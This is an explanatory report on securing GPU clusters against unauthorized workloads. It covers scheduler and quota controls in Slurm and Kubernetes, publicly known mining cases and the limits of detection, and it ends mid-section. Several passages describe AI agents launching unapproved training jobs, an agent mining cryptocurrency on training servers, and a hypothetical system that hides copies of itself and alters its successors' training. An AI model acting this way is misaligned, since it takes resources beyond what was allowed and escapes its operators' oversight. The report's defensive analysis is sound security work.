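# Securing GPU clusters against unauthorized workloads

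## What is an unauthorized workload, and how does a GPU cluster run jobs?

A GPU cluster is a large group of servers that many people share and that compute mainly with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in artificial intelligence. Universities, cloud providers and AI companies run such clusters. Users submit jobs, each consisting of a program and a request for a number of GPUs for a length of time. An unauthorized workload is any computation that the cluster's operator did not approve. Cryptocurrency mining by intruders is a familiar example, but an employee's private project can also be unauthorized, as can a job that keeps running after its permission expires.

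Some GPU clusters are several hundred times larger than others. The university cluster in *DeepShare* (2026), a study of job scheduling, has 219 GPUs. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, describe two clusters at Meta with 24,000 GPUs in total. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a production cluster at the Chinese company Alibaba that has 155,410 GPUs and runs jobs from 81 departments.

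Most AI jobs are either training or inference. Training produces a model by running data through it and repeatedly making small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. All the GPUs in a training job work through each step together and constantly exchange results. The largest jobs use more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings, according to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests. It needs quick responses more than large coordinated groups of GPUs, and one copy of a model can often run on a few GPUs. An unapproved attempt to train a large model therefore tends to occupy many GPUs for a long time, while unapproved inference can be small.

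### The parts of a cluster

A guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology divides a cluster into four zones: access, computing, storage and management (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture*, 2024).

Users enter through the access zone, the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks. Its login nodes are ordinary servers where people edit code, move files and submit jobs. In the DGX SuperPOD, a cluster design from NVIDIA, the login nodes have no GPUs, and users reach them through a separate gateway machine.

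The GPUs are in the computing zone, inside servers called compute nodes. At Meta, each node has eight GPUs. A fast interconnect links the nodes so hundreds of them can work on one job. A second fast network often connects them to storage, which holds datasets and checkpoints (saved states of a model in training).

Administrators control the cluster from the management zone. Its head nodes install the operating system on every other machine, run the scheduler (the software that queues jobs and assigns GPUs to them) and collect telemetry, meaning readings such as power, temperature and utilization. Administrators also have a separate network that connects to a small controller in each server, which lets them switch a machine off or reinstall it even when its operating system has stopped responding.

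These zones are less isolated from each other than the diagram suggests. Guo and colleagues write that often only file permissions and the operating system separate one user from another, and that, depending on the configuration, full administrator rights ("root") on a single compute node may amount to root everywhere. Someone with that much control can run programs without going through the scheduler.

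### The life of a job

Suppose a researcher wants to train a model on 16 GPUs. Each server, or node, has eight GPUs, so the job needs two nodes. The cluster uses Slurm, an open-source scheduler from the company SchedMD. Kubernetes, the main alternative, differs in its details.

The researcher first logs in. The access zone checks a password and, on a well-run system, a second factor, and can reject the login. The management zone keeps the logs.

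From the login node, the researcher submits a script that states how many nodes the job needs and for how long. SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide* describes how Slurm handles the request. Slurm's central manager passes it through any custom filter the site has installed, then checks that the options are valid for this user. Nodes belong to partitions, which act as queues, and each partition can have its own limits on job size, running time and permitted users. A request that breaks a rule gets an error code. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Slurm User Manual* also says that Slurm rejects requests at submission if it cannot fulfil them. A valid request gets a job ID, which links the job's later records.

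If other jobs rank higher, the manager confirms only that this one could run on an empty cluster, then queues it. Meta ranks jobs by factors including their project's allocation and how long they have waited, and gives each group of users a maximum quota of GPUs. A job can wait in the queue for a long time without anyone having refused it.

When the job's turn comes, the scheduler picks nodes that are close together on the network and assigns all 16 GPUs at once, because the training program cannot start without all of them. If the nodes are busy, Slurm may evict a lower-priority job to make room. Meta allows this once the lower-priority job has run for two hours.

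At launch, Slurm issues a digitally signed credential that identifies the resources granted to the job, and the Slurm program on the first node verifies the signature before passing on the launch order. Each node checks that nobody has cancelled the job, sets up a container to keep track of its processes, switches to the researcher's user ID and starts the program.

While the job runs, telemetry accumulates on the head nodes. Meta also runs health checks every five minutes, and a serious failure takes the node out of service and sends the job back to the queue. These checks are for detecting faults in GPUs, network links and file systems, not misuse.

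The job ends when the program finishes, the researcher cancels it or its time limit runs out, which at Meta is seven days at most. Slurm signals the processes to stop, waits a set number of seconds and kills any still running. SchedMD's *Prolog and Epilog Guide* lists a cleanup script that runs on the compute node when a job ends, normally as root. Guo and colleagues recommend resetting the GPUs between jobs, since the last user's data may still be in their memory. The GPUs then go back to the pool. Slurm's accounting database, if the site has set it up, records the job as a whole and each step within it.

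These checks cover who is requesting resources, how much they want and for how long, but not what the program computes. The request includes a job name, but users can change job names and program names at will, as Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024) point out in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*. Someone with a valid account and enough quota can therefore pass every check above while running an unauthorized workload under an ordinary job name.

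### Three cases of unauthorized use

A workload is unauthorized if it meets at least one of three conditions. The first is that the person or program behind the job has no right to use the machine, as with a stolen password. The second is that they have a right to use the machine, but not for this work, which Jakobsche and Ciorba call "deviation from allocation purpose". The third is that the operator approved the job, but it uses more GPUs or more time than the approval allowed.

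When they work, login checks keep out people without access and scheduler limits stop users from exceeding their allowed resources, but no similar check exists for a job's purpose. To judge purpose, Jakobsche and Ciorba suggest comparing a program with what the user or group normally runs, with what the project's allocation is for, and with software that should never be on the system. They add that when a user suddenly runs completely different programs, the cause may be stolen credentials. An intruder with a valid password can therefore look much the same to the scheduler as an employee running a personal project.

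A researcher who uses a project's GPU time to train a private model is using it for the wrong purpose, provided the operator has said what the time is for. Many research clusters leave this vague, with some reason, because research needs can be hard to foresee. Kokolis and colleagues expect "constantly changing workloads with potentially unforeseen needs". The side project may be authorized if the policy permits open-ended exploration. Without a policy, nobody can determine whether it is authorized, so an operator who wants to enforce purposes has to write them down first.

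An experiment that somebody forgot to stop is wasteful, but it is not unauthorized as long as it stays within its time limit and quota. It becomes unauthorized when it runs longer than its approval allows. The scheduler ends such a job if the cluster has a firm time limit. Otherwise, the job can run for months without breaking a rule.

The hardest of these examples to classify is a job started under a user's login by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. Slurm attaches the user's ID to the job whether a person or a program submitted it, so the records look identical. If the user asked for experiments on the cluster, and the operator lets agents submit jobs, a training job within budget is authorized. If the user only asked the agent to fix a bug and it also launched a training job, nobody approved that job. It counts as wrong purpose even though the login was valid and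 the user didn't know about it. The definition depends on permission rather than intent, which helps here because an agent's intent would be difficult to establish.

### Who can start such a job

Which defences work depends on who is behind the job, since a defence is worth little if that party controls it.

| Party | What it controls | What the defender can still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | A stolen account or a compromised machine, and whatever is reachable from there | Login checks, scheduler limits, logs out of the account's reach |
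| Insider with an ordinary account | Own jobs, their code and their names | Scheduler limits, accounting records, telemetry |
| Insider with administrator rights | The scheduler, its rules and possibly its logs | Copies of logs on a separate system, a second person's approval, independent measurements |
| Tenant (a customer who rents GPUs) | The software on the rented machines, often including the operating system | Customer identity, billing, measurements from outside the rented machines |
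| AI agent | Whatever its user's account can do, at the speed of software | A separate identity and budget for the agent, human approval before launch |
| The operator itself | Hardware, software, logs and the building | Only what an outside verifier measures or can check independently |

The operator doesn't fit the definition well, because its own work always has its approval. The table includes it because a regulator, treaty partner or other outside verifier may want to know what the cluster is doing. In that case, the operator has declared certain work, and the concern is computation it left out of the declaration. Nearly every control in the life of a job is useless against the operator, because the operator configured them all.

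An administrator acting alone is in nearly the same position. Guo and colleagues count malicious insiders among the general threats to a cluster, and an insider with root access could change the scheduler's rules and then alter the evidence of the change.

### Why small jobs are hard to see

The researcher's 16 GPUs are 0.016 percent of a 100,000-GPU cluster. A 1 percent error in any cluster-wide reading, such as total power, corresponds to 1,000 GPUs, or more than sixty jobs of that size.

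Ordinary operation adds far more noise than that. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) analyzes 185 days of records from the Alibaba cluster, which grew from 111,321 to 155,410 GPUs in that time. The cluster gained an average of about 240 GPUs a day, fifteen times the 16 in question. Users requested only 43 percent of the GPU-hours that the cluster could supply, so it normally had spare capacity. Jobs also commonly held GPUs without using them, and 52.7 percent of the labeled job executions never became ready to compute.

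GPU utilization is also low on other clusters. *DeepShare* cites production studies with overall utilization of 25 to 52 percent, and the university cluster it examined averaged 19.8 percent over one week. Meta's research clusters appear much fuller, at 83 and 85 percent, but the figures may not be comparable because some statistics count every reserved GPU as used, while others count only busy ones.

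A two-node job doesn't stand out by its size either. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that on a cluster for developing language models, 76.9 percent of jobs ran on a single node and 86.4 percent on four or fewer. Alibaba's users mostly request one GPU, and they request more than eight for only 0.73 percent of executions. A 16-GPU request is therefore rarer there, but 0.73 percent of 40 million executions still averages roughly 1,600 a day.

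A high volume of jobs also means more false alarms. Meta's two clusters together receive about 11,600 jobs a day. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate jobs (its false-positive rate) would produce about 116 false alarms a day there, and about 2,200 at Alibaba's rate of about 219,000 executions a day. Inspecting each job more closely might reduce the number, but inspection takes computing power, and Guo and colleagues observe that users may value security only as long as it does not noticeably slow their work.

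A larger cluster makes statistical detection harder, but it has less effect on checking GPUs against job records. If an operator can match every GPU to an approved job, 16 GPUs running a program that belongs to no approved job will show up as 16 unexplained entries, whether the cluster has 200 GPUs or 200,000. This check catches a program that bypassed the scheduler, but not a job run for the wrong purpose, because that job has a proper entry.

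### What is at stake

The most obvious loss is capacity. Reserving 16 GPUs for 30 days takes up 11,520 GPU-hours. On a cluster like Meta's, which Kokolis and colleagues describe as fully loaded, other users' jobs wait in the queue while those GPUs are reserved. On a half-empty cluster, the immediate loss is smaller, mostly electricity and hardware wear, and the operator has less reason to notice.

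Data and model weights are usually worth more than the GPU time. Jobs run next to other people's jobs and read from shared storage, so an intruder who can run a job may also be able to read other people's data and weights. An intruder who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's restrictions. In a later security standard, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) list protecting AI models among the reasons for securing such systems.

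A less familiar concern is AI development that nobody has reviewed. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines AI systems that companies use internally before, or instead of, releasing them. These systems may have weaker safeguards than public ones and broad permissions to change code and execute commands. In the report's worst hypothetical scenario, a system covertly pursues its own goals, alters the training of its successors and keeps hidden copies of itself on the company's machines. This matters for GPU accounting because a company's safety review covers only the training runs and deployments it knows about, so an unapproved one escapes both the review and the scheduler's rules. A hidden copy of a model also needs processors to run, so the operator can look for it by checking what is running on the cluster's GPUs.

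## Who has run unauthorized jobs on large clusters, and how were they found?

Most publicly documented cases of unauthorized computing on large clusters involve cryptocurrency mining. Miners earn coins by running repetitive calculations that help maintain a digital currency's shared ledger. Their main costs are hardware and electricity, so mining on someone else's machine is nearly all profit. Outsiders have used stolen passwords, staff have used valid accounts, and some attackers have looked for clusters that anyone on the internet could reach.

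### University supercomputers in the United States

On October 28, 2026, Canada extradited Ryan James Roach, a 35-year-old from Saskatoon, to the United States to face hacking charges. *Officials extradite Canadian man to US for alleged cryptomining spree* (Kapko, 2026) describes the April 2022 grand jury indictment, which also names Mathiew James Stubbings, 41, of Ontario. No court has tried either man, so the details that follow are prosecutors' allegations.

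Two people allegedly broke into the networks of at least four universities in Massachusetts, New York, North Carolina and Tennessee from mid-2016 to late 2019. They allegedly looked for institutions that had supercomputers with security weaknesses, then stole login credentials and installed mining software, working through rented servers registered under false names.

It is unclear how much computing power the mining used or how long it lasted. At the peak, ten computers were running the mining software, according to the indictment as reported by Greig (2026) in *Canadian extradited to US for allegedly hacking schools*, but a "computer" here could be one server or something much larger. The indictment also says that at least one supercomputer lost "much of" its speed and power to the mining. The coin was Electroneum, which launched in 2017, so the pair cannot have mined it for the whole period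 of the alleged break-ins.

Repairs to one of the supercomputers cost an estimated $300,000 or more, according to the Canadian extradition ruling summarized in *A Saskatoon man is being held in a U.S. jail awaiting trial* (MacLean, 2026). Officials have not said how much the mining earned.

News coverage of the case gives more detail on how investigators traced the suspects than on how the universities noticed the intrusion. *Hacker Ran Crypto Mining via University Network* (2026), an article on a cryptocurrency industry site and a weaker source than the others, reports that the FBI used internet addresses, server logs, email accounts and hosting records. It also reports unstable networks and power disruptions at one university, which would have given staff a reason to investigate, but it doesn't say that these problems led to the discovery.

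Roach denies involvement. He told the Canadian court that he and Stubbings shared servers for unrelated business, and that Stubbings used them for the hacks without Roach's knowledge, MacLean reports. US investigators have search records showing that Roach researched security weaknesses in the target computers. Roach says he began those searches only after the attack was underway, to find out what Stubbings was doing. The judge thought Stubbings appeared to be the principal actor but still approved Roach's extradition, which requires enough evidence for a trial rather than proof of guilt. Roach is in custody awaiting a detention hearing on January 7, 2027, and Stubbings's extradition case continues in Ontario.

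### The European intrusions of 2020

On May 11, 2020, the operators of ARCHER, then the UK's national academic supercomputer, closed it to users after finding that someone had compromised its login nodes. The same day, the organization that coordinates research computing in the German state of Baden-Württemberg took several clusters offline. Over the following days, the Swiss national supercomputing center and centers in Jülich, Dresden and Munich also shut out their users.

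The security team at EGI, a federation of research computing centers, published notes on two series of attacks. In both, the intruders moved between institutions using stolen credentials for SSH, the standard tool for logging in to a remote machine. Researchers often have accounts at several centers, so one stolen credential can give access to more than one of them. EGI found that one group was mining Monero, a cryptocurrency, at sites in China, Europe and North America. It described the purpose of the other series as unknown. Press coverage tended to attribute both series to mining, though EGI had linked only one to it.

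Monero's mining algorithm favors CPUs over GPUs, so most of the stolen computing time was on CPUs. But the weakness was in the access zone, and a GPU cluster with the same login arrangements would have had it too.

EGI's notes included technical traces that other centers could search for on their own machines. Several centers closed within a week, which suggests that warnings between institutions exposed some of the intrusions, although the centers published little about what first alerted anyone. One of the mining operations ran only at night, when staff were less likely to notice it.

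ARCHER stayed closed for more than a week. Its operators cancelled every existing password and SSH key, and afterwards required users to log in with both a password and a key.

### Staff, contractors and researchers

Some unauthorized jobs are run by people who already have legitimate access. In a March 2014 report to Congress, the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation described a researcher who had mined bitcoin on supercomputers at two universities. The researcher used more than $150,000 worth of computing time funded by the foundation to produce bitcoin worth between $8,000 and $10,000, and claimed to have been running tests. Both universities concluded that the use was unauthorized and withdrew access, and the foundation suspended the researcher from government funding.

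*The Harvard Crimson* reported in February 2014 that someone had set up an operation to mine the cryptocurrency Dogecoin on Harvard's Odyssey research cluster. Harvard permanently barred the person from its research computing facilities.

An IT contractor at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had access to its supercomputers for work and used them to mine about A$9,400 worth of cryptocurrency in early 2018. The mining cost the agency more than A$76,000 in computing resources. The contractor pleaded guilty, and in 2020 a Sydney court imposed a 15-month sentence to be served in the community.

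The best-known Russian case took place at the nuclear weapons research center in Sarov, a closed city east of Moscow. In February 2018 the center confirmed that employees had tried to use its computers for cryptocurrency mining. The BBC, citing the Russian news channel Mash, reported that security staff noticed when the employees connected a supercomputer, which was supposed to stay offline, to the internet. Russian courts convicted three employees in 2019. One went to prison for more than three years, another received a suspended sentence and the third paid a fine.

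These are wrong-purpose cases, and a login check would have let most of these people through. Sarov is a partial exception, because connecting the machine to the internet broke a rule that security staff could check without knowing anything about the program.

### Ray clusters open to the internet

Ray is an open-source framework, developed mainly by the company Anyscale, that spreads AI work across many machines. For years, its interface for submitting jobs required no authentication. Anyscale maintained that Ray belongs inside a trusted private network, where something else controls access. Some operators left it reachable from the internet anyway, so strangers could run programs on their clusters.

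The security company Oligo reported in *ShadowRay* (2024) that attackers had been exploiting this since at least September 2023, about seven months before the report. Oligo found cryptocurrency-mining software on compromised clusters, some of it running on GPUs. The machines also exposed passwords and access keys for databases and AI services, which could be worth far more than the mined coins. Oligo estimated that the machines attackers might have reached were worth almost a billion dollars in total. This figure does not measure how much computing was stolen.

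*ShadowRay 2.0*, published by Oligo in November 2025, describes a second wave of attacks, in which attackers used compromised clusters to find and infect others. They distributed their code through an account on the developer platform GitLab, then moved to GitHub within days when GitLab removed the account in early November. Their miners used only part of each machine's capacity and ran under ordinary-looking program names. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report, though not all of them were necessarily compromised.

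An alarm for unusually busy processors could miss miners that limit their processor use in this way. Matching every running program to an approved job would be more reliable if the approvals come from outside Ray, because a job that an attacker submits through Ray's interface may look like any other in Ray's records. The more basic fix is to keep the interface off the public internet and require a login.

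### What gave them away

| Case | Access | Known scale | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US universities, 2016–2019 (alleged) | Stolen credentials and malware | Ten computers at the peak | Not public; investigators later traced servers and accounts |
| European centers, 2020 | Stolen SSH credentials | Many centers; computing time unknown | First sign not public; centers shared warnings |
| US science foundation researcher, reported 2014 | Valid accounts | More than $150,000 of computing time | Not public |
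| Harvard, 2014 | Access to the research cluster | Not public | Not public |
| CSIRO, 2018 | Contractor's access | More than A$76,000 of resources | Not clear from press reports |
| Sarov, 2018 | Employees' access | Not public | Reportedly, a forbidden internet connection |
| ShadowRay, from 2023 | Interface with no login | Unknown number of clusters | Outside security researchers |

For most of these cases, the public record includes a suspect, a cost or a criminal sentence, but not the first sign that something was wrong (the last column). Other operators would find that sign more useful than the sentence.

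In the cases where the first sign of misuse is known, it came from the network or from outside the organization. For example, firewall alerts exposed an AI agent that had begun mining cryptocurrency on Alibaba's training servers. None of these cases is publicly known to have been first detected through GPU readings. This is weak evidence against GPU monitoring, because several of the cases involved CPUs and many sites may not have been monitoring their GPUs for misuse.

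Accounting records must have helped at some stage, because the science foundation and CSIRO could put a price on the lost computing time, which normally requires a record of who used what. But totals calculated afterwards don't show that the records triggered an alert while the jobs were running. An insider's mining job can have a proper accounting record, so somebody still has to check whether the project needed that job.

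Unauthorized use is easier to spot on a bill when GPUs are rented than when they are owned. A company that rents GPUs by the hour is charged more if an intruder starts new machines, but it may see no change if the intruder uses machines it was already renting. A university that owns its cluster gets an electricity bill for the whole building, and a few extra busy servers are easy to overlook in that total.

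Other users are likely to complain only on a crowded cluster, where they may ask why the queue is so long or why their programs have slowed down.

### Why mining dominates the record

Mining earns money immediately. The miner needs no customers, data or special skill in AI, and can sell the coins without explaining where the computing power came from. Someone who trains a model on stolen GPUs has to assemble a dataset, keep the job running to the end and then find a use for the result. Mining also divides into small independent pieces, so a miner who loses one machine loses only its future earnings, while a large training job can stop altogether when one of its nodes disappears.

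Mining cryptocurrency on stolen computing time is wasteful. The bitcoin in the science foundation case was worth 5 to 7 percent of the computing time that produced it, and the CSIRO contractor earned about 12 percent of what the mining cost the agency. Both would have lost money if they had paid for the machines themselves.

Mining is also easier to recognize than most other misuse. A miner usually joins a pool, a group that combines its members' computing power and shares the rewards. For as long as the mining runs, the miner's program receives small units of work from the pool's server and returns results, often in a standard format and to a publicly known address. Compute nodes on a research cluster rarely have a reason to contact such servers, so a firewall rule can block the connection and alert staff. Encryption and intermediate servers make the traffic harder to identify, but a cluster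 that allows outside connections only to approved addresses can block it without identifying it. Software can also recognize mining from measurements of the processors.

Unapproved training or inference doesn't have to produce traffic like that. An employee with a private model may use the same software, datasets and storage as everyone else, and need no outside connection until they copy out the results. Until then, the job's network traffic looks like that of approved work.

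Mining may dominate the known cases because it pays, in which case other kinds of unauthorized computing may be uncommon. But if mining dominates because it is easy to spot, other kinds may be common and mostly undetected. Both explanations are probably true to some degree, but we can't tell from the known cases how much each contributes.

### Why known cases cannot give the true rate

A case becomes public only if someone detects it and someone then discloses it, so the expected number of public cases is the true number multiplied by the chance of detection and the chance that a detected case is disclosed. If operators detect 20 percent of unauthorized jobs and disclose a tenth of those, ten public cases would correspond to about 500 in total. If they detect only 2 percent, the same ten cases would correspond to about 5,000. Nobody has measured either probability across the industry, so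 the true number can't be reliably estimated this way.

Known cases also misrepresent the mix of unauthorized jobs, because some kinds are more likely to be detected than others. If there were 100 mining jobs and 100 secret training jobs, and operators caught 20 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second, they would find 20 mining jobs and one training job. Mining would appear twenty times as common among the known cases.

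Differences in disclosure also skew the set of known cases. Most of the institutions named above are universities or government bodies, and several cases became public through a prosecution or an inspector general. A private company that catches an employee running a personal project can end the matter with a warning or a dismissal, and it has little to gain from telling its customers. The shortage of insider cases from commercial AI companies is therefore weak evidence that their insiders behave better.

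Cases can also take years to become public, so any count made today will miss some that are already under investigation. The alleged intrusions at US universities began in 2016, and the indictment came in 2022. CBC News' *Sask. man ordered for extradition to U.S. over university hacking* (2026) reports that a judge ordered the extradition on May 7, 2026.

An operator can estimate how common unauthorized jobs are on its own cluster by thoroughly checking a random sample of jobs, whether or not they look suspicious. If it checks 300 and finds no unauthorized ones, it can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of its jobs are unauthorized. (When a check finds none, the upper limit is about three divided by the number of jobs checked.) On a cluster that runs thousands of jobs a day, there could still be dozens of unauthorized ones. The estimate also assumes that the inspectors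 would recognize an unauthorized job and that they drew the sample from a complete list of jobs. A list taken from the scheduler would omit any program that was run without it.

The operator can also test its detection by having a trusted team run harmless unapproved jobs without warning the staff who monitor the cluster. If the staff find 12 of 40, they are catching roughly 30 percent of jobs of that kind. The rate may be lower for real offenders, who have more reason to hide and may think of methods the test team did not.

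## How do identity checks and scheduling rules stop unapproved jobs?

Before a job starts, a scheduler can check who submitted it and how much computing it requests. An identity check would have kept strangers from submitting programs to the open Ray clusters, but it would not have stopped the researcher who mined bitcoin with a valid account, because neither check shows what a job is for.

### How Slurm identifies a user

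The login node checks a researcher's password before they submit a job to Slurm. Slurm still has to confirm that the request comes from that user, since it travels between machines over a network. The login node creates a credential containing the user's ID and group ID, and the machine that receives the request validates the credential. SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins* describes two ways to do this: a separate program called MUNGE, and a plugin that Slurm has included since version 23.11. Both rely on a secret key copied to every machine in the cluster.

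Anyone who can read the key could forge credentials in other users' names. SchedMD therefore tells sites to make the key file unreadable to ordinary users, but someone with root access to a compute node can still read it. If the key leaks, the site has to replace it on every machine. Since version 24.05, Slurm's own plugin can accept several keys at a time, each with an expiry date, so administrators can replace one without restarting the whole cluster at once.

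Websites and automated tools often identify a user with a token, a signed piece of text that contains a username and an expiry time. Slurm's tokens last 30 minutes by default, according to SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication*, and users can create their own unless an administrator disables this. Some sites let another login system issue the tokens. SchedMD equates the ability to issue tokens with "the power of root on a cluster", because the issuer can sign a token for any user. A token works for whoever holds it, including a thief or an AI agent.

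### Accounts and limits in Slurm

Slurm's accounting database has an account for each project and links users to it. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* calls each link an association, which consists of a cluster, an account, a user and sometimes a partition. Administrators can set limits on an association or the whole account, such as how many GPUs it may use at once.

Slurm doesn't enforce resource limits until an administrator turns enforcement on. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* lists separate options for rejecting users without an association, applying numerical limits and controlling access to service classes. A site can enter a limit for every project and enforce none of them, so an auditor should check which options are on before relying on the limits.

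A service class, which Slurm calls a quality of service (QOS), is a named set of priorities and limits that a job can request. An example from AWS Labs, Amazon's collection of open-source cloud projects, defines three classes. Research jobs can run for up to 72 hours and preempt low-priority jobs. Interactive sessions, used for debugging, can run for up to an hour and share a limit of four GPUs. Low-priority jobs can run for up to 24 hours, with at most ten per user.

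Slurm limits can be set in several places, and when they conflict, Slurm generally uses the first it finds. It checks service classes, then the user's association, then the project's account. In SchedMD's example, a partition's service class allows 20 running jobs and the user's association allows four, so the user can run 20. Because a generous service class can override a strict user limit, the operator needs to restrict who can request that class. This requires a different enforcement option from the one that applies the limits.

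Sites can also write their own checks. Slurm runs them on every submission, whichever command the user typed, and they can reject a job or change its settings, according to SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API*. One common check requires every job to state a time limit. Another requires users to name a GPU model, because Slurm doesn't apply a limit on one model to a request that leaves the model unspecified. Sites also have to apply the same rules when users modify jobs that are still waiting.

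Site-written checks have to be fast. A check written in Lua, the scripting language SchedMD recommends, handles one job at a time and blocks most of the central manager's other work while it runs. At a rate like Alibaba's, about 2.5 job executions a second, a one-second check could not keep up. A check can compare a request with a list, but a decision that needs a person has to happen outside the check.

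### A project with 64 GPUs

Suppose an operator grants a project 64 GPUs for 14 days, or 21,504 GPU-hours. Slurm measures such budgets in GPU-minutes, so the administrator limits the project's account to 1,290,240 GPU-minutes in total and 64 GPUs at once. Members then submit four jobs.

| Request | GPU-hours | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 GPUs for 100 hours | 3,200 | Starts | Within both limits |
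| 128 GPUs for 100 hours | 12,800 | Refused | Exceeds 64 GPUs at once |
| 40 GPUs for 50 hours, while the first job is running | 2,000 | Waits | Would bring the total to 72 GPUs |
| 8 GPUs for 100 hours, running a mining program | 800 | Starts | Within both limits |

The 128-GPU job would fit the project's total budget, so only the cap on simultaneous GPUs stops it. By default, Slurm leaves this job in the queue until someone raises the cap. A flag described in SchedMD's *Quality of Service (QOS)* makes Slurm reject it at submission instead. The flag has no effect on the 40-GPU job, which is small enough to run once the first job finishes.

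The total budget needs two more settings to work as intended. Slurm normally reduces recorded usage over time. If recorded usage halves every seven days, then a week after the project spends its whole budget, it can use half that amount again, or 10,752 GPU-hours. A second flag can prevent this reduction, but only for a budget set on a service class. Since this budget is on the project's account, the administrator has to turn off the reduction for the whole cluster or move the budget to a service class reserved for the project. The other setting controls whether Slurm starts jobs that the remaining budget can't cover. Suppose the project has 1,000 GPU-hours left and submits another 32-GPU job of 100 hours. Slurm may start the job, then kill it and the project's other GPU jobs when the budget runs out after about 31 hours. With the "safe" option, Slurm starts a job only if the budget covers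 the full time requested.

Neither limit includes the end date, so on day 14 an administrator or a script has to remove the project's associations. Slurm then immediately cancels the project's running and waiting jobs. The same step works in an emergency, whereas lowering a limit doesn't stop jobs that are already running.

The mining program passes every check. Its owner has a valid account, its eight GPUs are well under the cap, and its 800 GPU-hours are less than 4 percent of the budget. If Slurm enforces the budget, a thief with a member's password can take at most 21,504 GPU-hours through this account. A smaller budget would reduce the possible loss, but a project member could still misuse whatever GPU time the project has.

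### How Kubernetes checks a job

Kubernetes runs programs in pods, each made up of one or more containers. A container starts from an image, a file that packages a program with the other software it needs. Users create pods by sending requests to a central server, which authenticates the user and then checks whether the user has permission for the action. The server then passes the request through a series of checks called admission controllers. Some can change the request, others can only accept or reject it, and a single rejection stops the request, according to the Kubernetes documentation.

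The operator divides the cluster into namespaces, typically one per team, and gives each user a role that lists what they can do there. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains that rules can only add permissions, not remove them, so the operator has to grant narrow roles from the start. The standard administrator role for a namespace doesn't allow changes to the namespace's quota, so a team leader can't use it to raise the team's own limit. The standard editor role lets users run pods under any service account (an identity for programs) in the namespace and thereby gain that account's permissions, so powerful service accounts belong in namespaces where few people can create pods.

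The administrator sets a quota of 64 GPUs on the example project's namespace. Kubernetes adds up the GPUs requested by all unfinished pods there and rejects any new pod that would exceed the quota. This works poorly for large training jobs because Kubernetes checks the quota one pod at a time. If the 128-GPU job consists of 16 pods with eight GPUs each, Kubernetes can accept the job, create eight of its pods and reject the others. The job then holds 64 GPUs and may be unable to start.

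The quotas described in Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* also limit how many GPUs a project can use at once, not its total GPU time. The example project can use at most 21,504 GPU-hours (64 GPUs for 14 days) if the operator closes it on schedule. Limiting it to 5,000 GPU-hours in total, while still allowing 64 GPUs at once, would require an additional tool.

Kueue, an add-on from the Kubernetes project, prevents half-started jobs by holding the whole job in a queue and creating its pods only when the queue's quota can cover them. Administrators can also stop a queue from admitting new jobs and choose whether to evict those already running, which lets them close the project on day 14.

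However, a project can exceed its quota in Kueue. Kueue's *Cluster Queue* explains that queues in the same group can borrow each other's unused quota, and by default the amount they can borrow has no separate limit. If other teams in the group had 64 unused GPUs, the 128-GPU job would start. To make 64 a firm maximum, the administrator has to set the project's borrowing limit to zero.

Kueue's guides describe two other gaps and a fix for each. First, depending on its configuration, Kueue may manage only jobs that name a queue. *Setup manageJobsWithoutQueueName* describes a setting that suspends any job that doesn't name one. By default, this setting covers every namespace except two that hold system software. Second, Kueue calculates usage from what a job requests, so a job that requests nothing counts as zero. *Setup a Job Admission Policy* gives an example rule that rejects any container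 without a stated request. That rule applies only in namespaces that the administrator has labeled, so a new namespace needs its label before anyone uses it.

### Checking what a job is for

Many academic centers require a written proposal stating a project's purpose before they grant computing time. ACCESS, the US program that gives researchers time on academic supercomputers, launched in 2022 with four levels of review. The smallest grants required only a short overview, while the largest required a proposal of up to ten pages. A company could ask for less, perhaps a paragraph naming the model, the data and the expected number of GPUs.

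Project review gives staff an approved purpose to compare jobs with. This makes misuse easier to establish, since a member of a language project can't easily argue that mining cryptocurrency was within its scope. But the review happens before the first job, so it can't detect mining that starts later.

Slurm can attach a label called a workload characterization key to each job to declare its type, and can stop users from choosing labels that an administrator hasn't granted them. A project approved only for inference might have no "training" label, for example. Slurm doesn't compare the label with the program, so the owner of the mining program could still choose "inference". But that label is a specific claim that someone can later check against measurements of the GPUs.

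Signed images go further by restricting which software a job can run. The operator's build system makes an image from reviewed code, computes a digest (a short code that changes if anything in the image changes), and signs the digest with a private key. When a user submits a job, a program outside the main Kubernetes server looks up the signature and verifies it with the matching public key. Kubernetes' *Policies* lists this as one use of external admission checks. The job should identify its image by digest, since an ordinary version name can later point to a different image.

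The operator has to decide whether to allow or refuse images when the verification service is down. Kubernetes has a built-in way to send image checks to such a service, which is off by default, and the sample configuration in its documentation allows images if the service fails. Refusing them is safer, but then a fault in that one service can stop every new job on the cluster from starting.

A signature shows where an image came from but reveals little about what the job will compute. A typical AI image includes Python and will run any script the user supplies, so someone could use a signed image to run a mining script from shared storage. The operator can prevent this by requiring the job's code to be inside the signed image and blocking the container from executing anything else. On Slurm clusters, users often run programs directly from their home or project directories, without an image.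 Restricting those programs requires controls on the compute node as well as in the scheduler.

A list of approved software has a similar weakness if it identifies programs by name, because users can rename them. A list of digests is much stricter. It suits an inference service that runs the same program for weeks, but a researcher who edits a training script 20 times a day would need 20 new entries. An operator could reasonably require approved digests on the GPUs that serve customers, but accept any code from known users on the research GPUs and monitor those GPUs more closely.

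### A second person's approval

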